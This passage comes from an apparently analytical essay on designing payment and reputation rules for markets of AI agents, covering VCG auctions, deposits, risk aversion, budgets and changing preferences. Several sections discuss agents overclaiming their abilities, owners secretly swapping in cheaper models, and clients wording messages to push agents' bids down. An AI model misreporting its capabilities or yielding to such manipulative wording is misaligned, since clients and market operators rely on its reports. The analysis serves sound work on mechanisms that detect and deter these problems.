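*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* proposes a trust layer above A2A and MCP that would organise this memory. Each agent would publish its success rate for a skill, the test that produced it, the test's size and date, the underlying model's version and an expiry date. Clients could check the claim with tasks whose answers they already know. An independent attester could also test the agent and publish a signed record that others can reproduce. The results of real jobs would update the agent's reputation, and the agent could stake money that it would lose if its claim proved false.

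The proposal's central condition is that sustaining a false claim must cost more than it brings in. In its simulation, agents chose whether to invest in reliability. Almost none did without the trust layer, but 58 per cent did with it when a false claim cost one and a half times what it gained. Overclaiming fell sharply just as the cost passed the gain, but the model's assumptions guarantee this result, so the simulation can't show how high the cost would be in a real market.

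Reputation is a weak substitute for a deposit when a new identity is cheap. Suppose D keeps winning work by claiming certainty, and the market excludes it after its first failure. D earns 7 tokens a job and lasts 1.25 jobs on average, so it makes 8.75 tokens before it has to start again under another name. To stop this, a new identity must cost at least 8.75 tokens, the same as the deposit that would have deterred D. Excluding agents after one failure is also too strict, because the market would lose B after an average of ten jobs. If the market waits for a third failure, D makes 26.25 tokens under each name. An entry fee of that size would shut out many of the small owners that a deposit would. Shao and colleagues chose immediate fines partly because the devices in their market come and go too often to build up a record.

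The trust layer has similar trouble with newcomers. An honest agent with no history must rely on tests, while established agents keep attracting the work that maintains their reputation. An attester could also collude with a provider until clients had seen enough poor results to notice. The proposal would have attesters post bonds, but they would then face the deposit problem.

Under the proposal, an agent that changes version loses its earlier evidence and has to prove itself again. This is sensible, but it penalises owners who improve their agents often and announce it. As with IEMAS, a secret switch to a cheaper model goes unnoticed until it affects the results. Suppose B's success probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the market investigates any agent with at least three failures in ten jobs. The market would catch the weaker B 62 per cent of the time and would wrongly investigate the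 original B 7 per cent of the time.

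## What a token payment is worth to an AI agent

Fines, deposits and the loss of future work deter false reports only if whoever controls the report minds losing tokens. So far we have assumed this by treating the owner and the model as a single participant. If we separate the two, a payment can affect a report in three ways.

### Three routes from payment to report

Payments can first influence B's report through B's owner, who keeps the payments, owes the fines, pays for the computing, and sets up the model to earn as much as possible. This works even if the model has no desires of its own, as long as it follows its instructions. VCG theory describes this case, with the owner as the participant, because the same party bears the cost, receives the payment and controls the report. The theory stops applying if the owner gives the model a goal other than profit, or if the model carries out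 its instructions badly.

The second route is training, in which a developer can let a model bid in many simulated auctions and use its profit as the reward. This strengthens whatever behaviour earned more. Shao and colleagues' electricity-trading agents learned this way. The reward has to include costs and fines, and the simulated market has to resemble the real one. VCG theory identifies the report with the highest reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In the earlier second-price auction, A earned 10 tokens whether it bid 10, 20 or 25. If B bid 30 in every training round, training would not favour the honest bid of 20 over the other two. Rivals' bids have to vary enough that every false bid sometimes earns less than the honest one.

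On the third route, the model itself acts as if it wanted the tokens offered in a prompt, without being told to earn them. The model would need information about the payment and would have to change its behaviour to get it. If it did, and if a token were always worth the same to it, the VCG proof would apply to the model directly, whatever its owner intended.

### What models do when someone offers them a reward

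Language models can rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another. A ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest correctly 94.4 per cent of the time on average.

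Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In the prompt, Zhou and Ackerman promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language-model judges compared the entries without seeing the promise. The researchers also ran the comparison with other changes to the prompt.

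| First version | Second version | Share of decided comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong instruction to do well | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and it did not improve when the gap between the two outcomes was larger. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. The other rows show that the models could vary their work and that the judges could tell when they did. The last row also shows that models don't ignore every stated consequence, although Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

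*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models perform better when promised money. Twenty-three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempted eight short tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving a small sudoku or counting the zeros in a grid. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another ruled out any pay. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each prompt. Average accuracy was 68.6 per cent with the promise and 68.1 per cent without it, a difference that chance easily explains. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6 per cent with or without the promise.

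Belotti and colleagues argue that this happens because a model always exerts its maximum effort. That can't be true in general, because Zhou and Ackerman's instruction to do well clearly improved the writing. Puzzles with one right answer leave less room for improvement than writing does, and Belotti and colleagues also limited the length of each answer, including the model's reasoning. Their finding still agrees with an earlier test on difficult academic questions. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that tips and threats had no meaningful overall effect, though they changed the results on individual questions unpredictably.

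These experiments measure the quality of work, but VCG payments are meant to influence what an agent chooses to report. Rewards and preferences seem to affect choices more than the quality of work. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) offered five older models a choice between two tasks, and a model was more likely to pick a task that came with a promised $1,000. The promise had mixed effects on how well the models then worked. In four of the five models, a threat to take money away had a stronger effect than a promise to pay it.

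Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* Five models' rankings of 72 possible donation recipients closely predicted which ones they recommended to users. When a correct answer would supposedly earn money for one of the recipients, the rankings made little difference to accuracy. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks with software tools, no model showed a detectable effect, though the test was too small to rule out a slight one. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may override their other preferences.

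Models do respond to penalties in a resource they have to manage. In the farming game *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove tractors with a limited supply of fuel. Hitting a rock used up 10 units of fuel and damaged the tractor, and no model hit more than about 1 per cent of the rocks. Hitting a hay bale carried no penalty, and when the instructions didn't mention morality, every model drove over at least 99 per cent of the bales in its way.

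Economists can also use a model's choices to estimate what it would pay for something. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose hotel rooms for a user from 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and other features. Dividing a feature's effect on the choice by the effect of raising the price by one Hong Kong dollar gives the amount the model would pay for that feature.

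| | Value of access to the hotel's club (HK$) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,874 |
| GPT-4o | 1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 849 |
| Human guests, in an earlier study | 437 |

All three models preferred lower prices and better rooms, so their choices made economic sense. But a shorter description of the club cut Llama's figure to 864. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's figure rose to HK$92,562, almost thirty times the price of the most expensive room. That rise is sensible, since price hardly matters to such a traveller. It also suggests that the value a model puts on money comes largely from its instructions, as the first route requires.

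Even a model that cared about its own earnings might not fit the VCG proof, which assumes that a participant cares only about its own costs and payments. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that most models prefer equal splits when dividing money. If A's model had that preference, it might raise its bid to let B have the job. Questioning the model beforehand might not reveal this preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict how games would end, and the prediction errors were most consistent for the model's own payoff.

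An operator therefore has little reason to expect tokens to keep a model honest unless its owner has told it to earn them. The next question is whether tokens have a constant value to the owner, as quasi-linear utility requires.

### Owners who dislike risk

Under the result-based rule, B gains 15 tokens after costs with probability 0.9 and loses 85 with probability 0.1. The average is a gain of 5, but a small firm might prefer a safe income. A standard way to describe this is *constant absolute risk aversion*, in which the utility of gaining x tokens is −e^(−ax), and a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. The lottery is then worth the same to the owner as a certain payment of

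−(1/a) × ln(average of e^(−ax))

With a = 0.01, this is −100 × ln(0.9e^(−0.15) + 0.1e^(0.85)), or about −0.86 tokens, so B's owner would rather not win the job, even though B is the best agent for it.

An honest report is therefore no longer B's best choice. B's owner breaks even on the job when the best surplus without B is 54.1, so B should report a surplus of 54.1 instead of 60, which it could do by claiming a success probability of 0.841. C, with a surplus of 55, then gets the job.

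If all three owners had a = 0.01, they would all lower their reports, to about 18 for A, 54.1 for B and 51.8 for C. B would win again, on better terms than before. But if all three had a = 0.05, B would report about 14.9 and C about 17.5. C would get the job despite its lower surplus, because it is less likely to pay a fine. Owners may also differ in how much they dislike risk. A large firm that hardly notices a single fine might have a = 0.001, and the original lottery would be worth 4.5 tokens to it. Result-based payments therefore favour large owners, as deposits do.

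Errors in judging the work make the problem worse. When the judge fails 5 per cent of good work and passes 15 per cent of bad work, the corrected payments make B's job worth −6.8 tokens to the cautious owner. By contrast, risk aversion does no harm in a second-price auction where every agent is certain to succeed, because the winner knows its cost and receives a fixed price. The model may also add its own caution, as it did in an experiment with work contracts described later.

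### Budget limits

Clients may have limited budgets, like owners who can't afford a deposit. Suppose B has two free hours, and clients X and Y compete for them. X values each hour at 10 tokens but has only 10 tokens to spend. Y values each hour at 6 tokens and has plenty of tokens.

If both are honest about their values, the VCG rule gives X both hours and charges it 12 tokens, which is the value Y loses by getting neither. X can't pay that much, so it does better to claim that it wants only one hour. Y then gets the other, and X pays 6 tokens for an hour it values at 10.

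Economists usually model a budget as a hard limit, as *Clinching Auctions with Online Supply* (2012) does. A bidder's utility is value minus payment if the payment is within the limit, and negative infinity if it is over. With such limits, no truthful auction can always maximise total surplus, according to *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009). Researchers therefore look for *Pareto-optimal* outcomes, where no other affordable outcome would make anyone, including the seller, better off without making someone else worse off.

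Shahar Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan proved that even this is impossible for identical items when both values and budgets are private. *Combinatorial Auctions with Budgets* (2010) summarises their theorem and the result that a *clinching auction* is both truthful and Pareto-optimal when the operator knows the budgets. In this auction, the price rises gradually, and a bidder secures an item at the current price as soon as the other bidders no longer want, or can no longer afford, all the remaining items. In the example, X can afford only one hour once the price passes 5, so Y secures an hour for 5 tokens. Y then drops out at 6, and X gets the other hour at that price.

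*Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) points out that this is the only auction with both properties, so an operator with other aims, such as higher revenue, cannot adjust it and keep both. The positive result also fails when clients want different combinations of items and keep those preferences private.

Prepaid accounts might help an operator that doesn't know its clients' budgets. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* shows that when the good can be divided finely, as computing time can, a bidder in the clinching auction never gains by understating its budget. The bidder might still overstate its budget, but a client can't easily do that if it has to pay the money in first. The paper also gives a way to handle private budgets by randomizing the auction.

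### Agents with instructions to win

An owner who wants to build up a record might tell its agent to win as many tasks as possible without making a loss overall. Advertisers already give automated bidders instructions of this kind. As *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) explains, an advertiser sets only a budget and a target return on its spending, and the software then bids in each auction. Its aim is to maximise the total value of the advertising space it wins, provided that

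total value won ≥ target × total payments

With a target of 1, this means winning as much as possible without an overall loss.

Suppose B is certain to succeed, can do any number of tasks at a cost of 30 each, and competes for four of them in separate second-price auctions. The best rival bids are 40, 32, 25 and 18.

| B's bid on every task | Tasks won | B's total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (honest) | 2 | 12 |
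| 20 | 3 | 7 |
| 15 | 4 | −5 |

If B's owner wants profit, B should bid 30 on the third task. If B is instructed to win, it should bid 20 and cover the loss with part of its profit from the first two tasks. A rival could have done the third task for 25, so the market loses 5 tokens of surplus.

*Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024) shows the same effect in advertising. An honest bid leaves the software with unused profit, so it multiplies all its bids by a common factor and raises that factor until the profit is gone. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey, derives that the optimal strategy for such a bidder is to bid in fixed proportion to value. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) makes the point for VCG in general that a factor of 1, which is honest bidding, always maximises ordinary profit but is usually wrong for a bidder whose goal is to win.

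The best factor also depends on the competition. If the first rival bid had been 31 instead of 40, B would have earned only 3 tokens on the first two tasks, too little to pay for the third, and a bid of 20 would have broken its instructions. So no single report is best for B regardless of what the others do. The operator can't easily correct for this, because it sees B's bids but not the instructions behind them.

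### Tokens with few uses

Tokens may be less useful than ordinary money. If owners can spend them only in the market where they earned them, an owner who already has plenty gains little from more. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) lists such points systems, budgets and risk aversion among the common exceptions to quasi-linearity.

Suppose w tokens are worth 100 × ln(1 + w/100) units of ordinary money to B's owner. The first token is worth about 1 unit, and each further token is worth less than the one before. B's computing costs 30 units.

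| Tokens the owner already holds | Value of one more token | Smallest payment that covers B's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 70 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 350 |

With 900 tokens in the account, B should ask for 350 and will lose the job to agents with higher real costs. Work then tends to go to owners who are short of tokens rather than those with low costs. When there are several tasks, B's earnings from the first also change how much it should charge for the second.

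An operator can avoid most of this by letting owners exchange tokens for ordinary money at a fixed rate. Paying in stablecoins, as OKX's marketplace does, has a similar effect.

### Decisions without usable money

If tokens had no value, the operator would have nothing to pay with. Suppose the owners of A, B and C vote on whether the market will use test X, Y or Z to judge work. The test with the most votes wins, and X wins a three-way tie. A's owner prefers Z, then Y, then X. B's owner votes for X and C's for Y. If A's owner votes honestly for Z, the tests tie and X wins, which is the worst result for A's owner. If A's owner votes for Y instead, their second choice wins.

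Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no voting rule satisfactorily solves this problem. If there are at least three options that can each win, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule doesn't use chance, then honesty is a dominant strategy only if one voter always decides. Money normally makes a solution possible, because A's owner can show how much it dislikes X by offering to pay to avoid it, and VCG payments make it optimal to state that amount honestly.

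Ma and colleagues found that the property essential to this solution is weaker than quasi-linearity. They call it *parallel*. An agent is parallel if the extra amount that would make it switch from one option to another doesn't depend on the price of the first option. B's owner in the previous example is not parallel. Suppose a summary costs B 30 units of ordinary money and a translation costs 70. If the owner starts with no tokens and would get 35 for the summary, it wants about 66 more for the translation. If it would get 100 for the summary, it wants about 98 more.

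When every agent is parallel, a version of VCG based on willingness to pay still makes honesty a dominant strategy. But suppose agents may have any quasi-linear preferences, and all but one may also have at least one type that isn't parallel. Then the only truthful rules that are deterministic, can select every option, never pay the agents and never leave an honest agent worse off are those that let one agent pick its favourite option from a fixed price list. If preferences can vary somewhat more, the last two conditions are unnecessary. It is enough for a token to have one of two values to an agent, depending on the option, even if those values are almost equal.

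This result is discouraging for shared decisions, such as the choice of a test, but less so for hiring, where each agent cares only about its own task and payment.

### Payment rules for other preferences

For a single task, an operator can ask for the lowest acceptable fee instead of the cost. The agent that names the lowest fee gets the job and is paid the second-lowest fee, as in Vickrey's auction. The owner with 900 tokens would honestly answer 350. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) traces this generalised VCG rule to a 2008 paper by Hiroki Saitoh and Shigehiro Serizawa.

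The same idea works with result-based payments if the operator asks each owner for the highest H it would accept, where the owner receives 100 − H for success and pays a fine of H for failure. The cautious owner of B would answer 54.1. The operator learns the owner's minimum terms, but can no longer separate B's ability from its cost or its owner's caution.

When tasks differ and each agent takes at most one, the operator can set a fee for each task and let agents choose. In the earlier example, the tasks are summarizing one contract and translating another.

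| | Profit from the summary (fee 40) | Profit from the translation (fee 80) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 |
| B | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A takes the translation, B is content with the summary, and C loses nothing by staying out. At higher fees, C would want a job too. These fees are also the exact VCG payments. When utility is not quasi-linear, the two methods can give different fees, but honesty remains a dominant strategy if the operator uses the highest fees at which no task attracts too many agents. The equivalent in a sale is the lowest prices at which supply meets demand. Ma and colleagues note that this rule is truthful for any utility that falls as the price rises. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (2026) shows that, when preferences can vary this widely, it is the only truthful rule that treats identical bidders equally, sells every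 item, never pays bidders and never leaves an honest bidder worse off for taking part.

In 2020, Tomoya Kazumura, Debasis Mishra and Serizawa published a study of truthful mechanisms for a wide range of preferences. According to Ma and colleagues, the three showed that such a mechanism in effect offers each participant a price list that its own report can't change. They also proved a uniqueness result similar to Holmström's, in which the choice of assignments largely determines the payments.

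These positive results depend on each agent taking only one task. When agents want several, Kazumura and Serizawa (2016) and Baisa (2020) proved that truthfulness and Pareto-optimality are generally incompatible without quasi-linear utility. An operator could keep honesty optimal within each round by limiting each agent to one task at a time, but an owner who values each additional token less would still have to consider how earnings in one round affect later bids.

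## Preferences that change with the prompt and with training

The VCG proof assumes that each agent has a single valuation, which stays the same when the agent reports, works and collects its payment. A language model's valuation can change within minutes, because each prompt brings new instructions and context. Suppose B's model puts the cost of a summary at 30 tokens under its bidding prompt and at 45 under its work prompt. Both answers are sincere, so it is unclear which one an honest report should contain.

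B's type depends on who bears the consequences. If B's owner will pay 45 tokens for computing once the work begins, B's type is 45, and a report of 30 is a mistake. A prompt may also change the model's preferences without changing the costs. VCG theory still requires the owner's valuation in that case, because the owner keeps the tokens, and the prompt matters only if it makes the model misreport that valuation.

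### How stable models' preferences are

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured twelve models' attitudes to risk by offering them pairs of investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent, and the model answered with a single letter. The researchers then fitted a value formula to each model's choices:

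value = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

The models' choices were orderly in most respects. No model favoured a portfolio that offered a lower return at a higher risk. Eight models sometimes had circular preferences, but seven of them did so in fewer than 5 per cent of the tests. All twelve models disliked risk, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011, where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk.

The preferences did not always stay orderly when the wording changed. Buchanan and Foster offered the seven open models the same portfolios in the original wording, as a compact list and in more neutral sentences. The table gives β for four of the models.

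| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

When β is about 0.0076, a portfolio with a return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 is as good as one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. According to these estimates, the two 8B models would take the safer portfolio under the original wording and the riskier one under the other two wordings, while the larger models would take the riskier one under all three.

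The order of the options mattered too, mostly in close cases. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the open models always chose it, wherever it appeared. When they had to trade return against risk, position alone decided 14 per cent of the choices, and when the formula rated the two portfolios equal, it decided 42 per cent. Asking four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing strengthened the effect of position in all four, but lowered β in two and raised it in the other two.

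This instability could change who wins a task. We saw earlier that a risk-averse owner may do best to report a surplus of 54.1 for B instead of 60. If one wording of the prompt makes B's model that cautious and another makes it indifferent to risk, B loses the task to C under the first wording and wins it under the second, even though its cost and ability are the same.

Training can set a preference more firmly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolios outside the training set, the trained models' values were 0.00009 and 0.0046. Training also made the model treat identical portfolios almost equally, whichever came first. An owner who can train a model could therefore give it their own attitude to risk. But the wording test covered only the untrained models, so the trained preference may still shift with the prompt. An owner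 who rents a model has less control, because the developer's next update may change its preferences without notice.

These experiments all used portfolios, and the main tests allowed no reasoning. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* examined whether preferences carry over between situations. Three recent open models, including Gemma 4 31B, played games in which they could pay into a shared fund, pay to avert a shared loss or draw on a shared resource. Prompts gave the models 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about their own earnings or caring equally about earnings and the environment. The researchers estimated how much weight each model put on its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. They also allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random errors, because a model that contributes little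 may be selfish or may have failed to look ahead.

The models' choices broadly followed the priorities in their prompts, although the weight they gave each priority varied with the model and the game. Weights estimated from fifteen preference tests, ten established and five new, did not consistently predict play, but weights estimated from one game helped predict play in the others. This suggests that models have preferences that persist under a given prompt, and that an operator would learn more about those preferences from an agent's past jobs than from a questionnaire.

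### Guo's proof that VCG fails

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, draws a much stronger conclusion. Its Theorem 5.2 states that VCG fails whenever two or more agents have preferences that depend on their prompts, in the sense that for some combination of prompts, honesty is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent. Guo's running example is a compliance assistant that serves a financial institution, its regulators and its auditors. The same model favours a lenient reading of the rules under one party's prompt and a strict reading under another's.

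The proof starts with an agent that prefers outcome a under its actual prompt but would prefer outcome a′ under a different one. The agent reports the valuation it would have under the other prompt, which switches the outcome from a to a′. Let D be the value the agent loses from the switch, measured by its valuation under the actual prompt, and let α be the total value the others lose.

The error is in the sign of the payment. Guo defines the payment as the others' value under the chosen outcome, minus the best they could reach without the agent. This is the standard VCG payment *to* the agent, the same formula used earlier to calculate A's 30 tokens. In the proof, Guo then subtracts this payment from the agent's utility, as though the agent were paying it. With that sign, the gain from lying is α − D, and Guo chooses the others' valuations so that α is larger than D.

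With the correct sign, the agent's gain from lying is

−D − α = −(D + α)

D + α is the total value lost in the switch. It can't be negative, because a has the highest total value when everyone reports honestly. The agent therefore never gains by lying.

Suppose A and the other participants must choose between tests X and Y for judging work. Under its actual prompt, A values X at 10 tokens more than Y, and the others together value it at 15 more. If everyone is honest, they get X. Under a different prompt, A would have valued Y at 30 tokens more than X. If A reports that valuation instead, they get Y. A then loses 10 tokens of value and must pay 15 for the others' loss, so lying leaves it 25 tokens worse off. In Guo's calculation, A instead receives 15 tokens for harming the others and comes out 5 ahead.

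The theorem is therefore wrong as stated. The agent has some valuation under any given prompt, and the usual VCG proof applies to that valuation. In the compliance example, the institution, the regulators and the auditors are three participants with three valuations, even if they all use the same model to report.

Guo acknowledges that the harmful prompts may be rare and that the argument assumes agents know their own valuation under the actual prompt. But VCG works in exactly that case. The thesis also estimates how often four older models, including GPT-4, depart from their best choice in simple games. It attributes 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points of the error rate to prompts that reverse a preference, and 11 to 19 points to ordinary mistakes. Guo recommends replacing VCG with obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, in which the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of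 deviating. These may be easier for models to follow, but this theorem gives no reason to abandon VCG.

### Bidding under one prompt and working under another

A problem arises when the prompt changes between the report and the work. In the original market, B's surplus of 60 exceeds C's 55. Suppose B bids under a prompt that describes a single reading of the contract. After hiring B, the client sends its full instructions, which require B to check every clause against the summary. This raises B's cost from 30 to 45 but leaves its success probability at 0.9.

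B still expects to receive 35 tokens, so it loses 10 on average instead of earning 5. Its true surplus was only 45, so C should have had the task, and the market loses 10 tokens as well, even though nobody lied. VCG payments make it optimal for B to report its type, but they can't help B predict what its type will be when the work starts.

If B's owner knows that the instructions may change, the honest report is a forecast of the cost. Suppose the work is equally likely to cost 30 or 45. An owner who cares only about average profit should report 37.5, which gives B a surplus of 52.5, and C gets the job. The owner can improve the forecast by testing the agent under the prompt it will use for the work. The operator can help by requiring the client to publish its full instructions with the task and by treating later additions as a new job.

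### Messages that change a bid

Other participants can write part of an agent's prompt, because the agent reads the client's listing before it bids, and perhaps messages from the client or rivals. Models acting as buyers respond to unsupported praise in a tool's description. A client might try similar language on sellers, for example by calling a difficult job routine or hinting at more work to come.

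Sun and colleagues analyse a second-price auction in which messages can move each agent's honest bid up or down by at most δ tokens without changing the facts of the task. Their auction is a sale, but the same reasoning applies to hiring. Suppose A, B and C are certain to succeed, at costs of 20, 30 and 40 tokens. If the client's message lowers every bid by 8, A still wins, but the price falls from 30 to 22. The client saves 8 tokens without knowing anyone's cost. If the message lowers every bid by 12, A is paid 18 tokens for work that costs it 20, so it loses 2 tokens by taking part, even though it intended to bid honestly.

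Messages can also change the winner if they affect agents differently. With δ = 6, A might bid 26 and B 24, so B would get the job even though its cost is 10 tokens higher. Sun and colleagues prove that the loss of surplus can't exceed 2δ, which is 12 here. They assume a value for δ rather than measuring it for real models, so the size of the danger is unknown.

Second-price payments don't protect against preferences that change with the prompt, because they remove an agent's reason to lie and the agent here isn't trying to lie. Sun and colleagues propose that each agent settle its private value before it reads any messages, then bid by a fixed rule that uses only this value and a standard description of the task. The description must be the same for any two messages that state the same facts. It is hard to write because a message may contain relevant facts that it should include, such as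 a warning that pages are missing. Its wording would have to be fixed too, because Buchanan and Foster gave their models the same numbers in all three versions and still changed some of the choices.

### Payments for types that change over time

When an operator can't prevent a type from changing, it can ask for a new report after the change. Suppose again that B's cost will be 30 or 45 with equal probability, and that B learns which when it reads the client's full instructions. If the operator waits until then, it can hire B when the cost is 30, for a surplus of 60, and C when it is 45, for a surplus of 55. The average surplus is 57.5, compared with 55 from choosing C at the start. B earns 5 tokens half the time, for an average of 2.5, which equals the average surplus its presence adds.

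Waiting isn't enough if the current assignment affects the agents' later types. An agent may improve with practice, for instance if its owner trains it on finished jobs. In 2010 Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki published the *dynamic pivot mechanism*, which extends VCG payments to such cases. In each period the agents report their current types, and the operator chooses the assignment with the highest expected present and future surplus. Each agent's net gain in that period equals its contribution to total surplus in the period, adjusted for its effect on what the others can achieve later.

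Suppose the client needs one summary today and another tomorrow. B's surplus is 60 on both days. C's is 55, but rises to 58 after it does one job.

| | Today | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus with B | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Surplus without B | 55 | 58 | 113 |
| B's average payment | 32 | 35 | 67 |
| B's average profit | 2 | 5 | 7 |

B should do both jobs. Today it receives 32 tokens, 3 fewer than the usual 35, because hiring B denies C the practice that would have made C more useful tomorrow. B's total profit of 7 is the difference between the two totals. Reporting honestly is best for B on each day, whatever the others' current types, as long as the others report honestly and everyone will be honest in future.

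This mechanism requires each agent to observe its own new type before the next decision. To calculate the 113 tokens in the example, the operator has to know which assignments were made and how likely each type is to change under each assignment, but it doesn't need to see the agents' costs. Given the assignments, each agent's type must change independently of the others'.

The dynamic pivot mechanism may need money from outside the market, but Susan Athey and Ilya Segal showed in 2013 how to balance the budget. Their mechanism bases each agent's payment on how much its latest report changes what the others can expect to gain from then on. The other agents fund this payment, and each one's share averages zero if the rest are honest, so none of them can reduce its share by misreporting. The mechanism needs the same observations as the dynamic pivot mechanism but relies more heavily on the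 probabilities. Honesty is best only on average, given correct beliefs about how the others' types change, and an agent may expect to lose by staying in.

Both mechanisms assume private values, so a claim about ability still needs a payment that depends on the result. AI agents may also violate the other conditions. B's owner can measure a change in computing cost, but may not notice that new wording has made the model more cautious. If the client writes the instructions, the client may know more about B's future cost than B does. When a developer updates a model, every agent built on it can change at once, so the changes aren't independent.

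### Bidders that learn

Some bidding software learns from its results, commonly by minimising *regret*, the difference between what it earned over many rounds and what the best single bid would have earned in those rounds. The owner enters a value or a cost, and the software tries different bids until its average regret is close to zero. If honesty is a dominant strategy in the auction, we might expect owners to do best by entering their true value or cost.

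Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, found that an owner can gain by misinforming its own agent in repeated second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, telling the agent the truth is a dominant strategy for every owner.

An agent that always loses has little to learn from. Suppose A and B compete for the same job every day, at costs of 20 and 30 tokens, and bids can't exceed 100. Once A's agent reliably bids below 30, B's agent earns nothing whether it bids 30, 60 or 90, so its bids need not settle at 30. A is paid whatever B bids, so if B's bids end up spread evenly between 30 and 100, A receives 65 tokens on average instead of 30.

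B's owner can take A's position by telling its agent that the job costs only 5 tokens. The agent then learns to bid below 20 and wins, and A's agent now learns nothing from losing. If A's bids spread evenly between 20 and 100, B's owner receives an average of 60 tokens a day for work that actually costs 30. Its daily profit rises from zero to 30 tokens, while the market loses 10 tokens of surplus each day because B's agent does the work instead of A's.

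B's gain from false information doesn't contradict the VCG proof, which takes the other agents' bids in a given round as fixed. B gains because the false information changes how A's agent learns to bid in later rounds. In a first-price auction, the losing agent gets better feedback. If B's agent starts bidding high, A's agent learns to ask for more, and B's agent can then win at a profit by bidding just above 30, which keeps B's bids close to its cost.

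Owners can also influence each other's agents directly. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that a second-price sale is not stable when owners can pay each other's agents, because the bidder with the highest value gains by paying the other agents to bid zero. A small payment is enough, since those agents would otherwise lose and earn nothing. In our hiring example, A's owner could pay the agents of B and C one token each for every bid of 100. A would then win the job for 100 tokens and make a profit of 78 instead of 10.

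Few language-model agents use a regret-minimising algorithm directly, and a model that knows the rules could bid its cost. But a developer who trains a model on profits from simulated auctions faces the same difficulty unless the rivals' bids vary enough.

An operator could give losing agents something to learn from by occasionally replacing the auction with a random price. For example, in one round in twenty, it could pick an agent, draw a price between 0 and 100, and hire the agent at that price if its bid was lower. With a cost of 30, B would earn 24.5 tokens on average in such a round by bidding 30, but only 18.4 by bidding 65. Bids that differ from B's cost would therefore earn measurably less, even if B never won an ordinary round. However, the client would sometimes have to hire an expensive agent at a high price.

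## Whether agents know their own abilities

An agent with stable preferences and no wish to lie can still mislead the market if it is wrong about its own ability. Suppose A sincerely believes that its success probability is 0.9, but it is actually 0.5. A reports 0.9, shows an apparent surplus of 70 and takes the job from B. Under the result-based rule, A receives 40 tokens for success and pays 60 for failure, so it expects a profit of 10 but loses 30 on average.

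| | B does the work | A does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Client's gain | 55 | 60 |
| A's profit | 0 | −30 |
| B's profit | 5 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 60 | 30 |

The fine protects the client, but it doesn't deter A. A liar would know that the job loses money, but A expects to gain from it. Too little confidence also does harm. If B believed its success probability was 0.8, it would report a surplus of 50, C would get the job, and the market would lose 5 tokens.

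An agent's self-knowledge has two parts. *Calibration* means that its probabilities match its results. For example, it completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a probability of 0.7. *Discrimination* means that it gives higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. An agent that completes half its tasks and gives every task a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the operator decide which tasks to give it.

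### Predictions before and during the work

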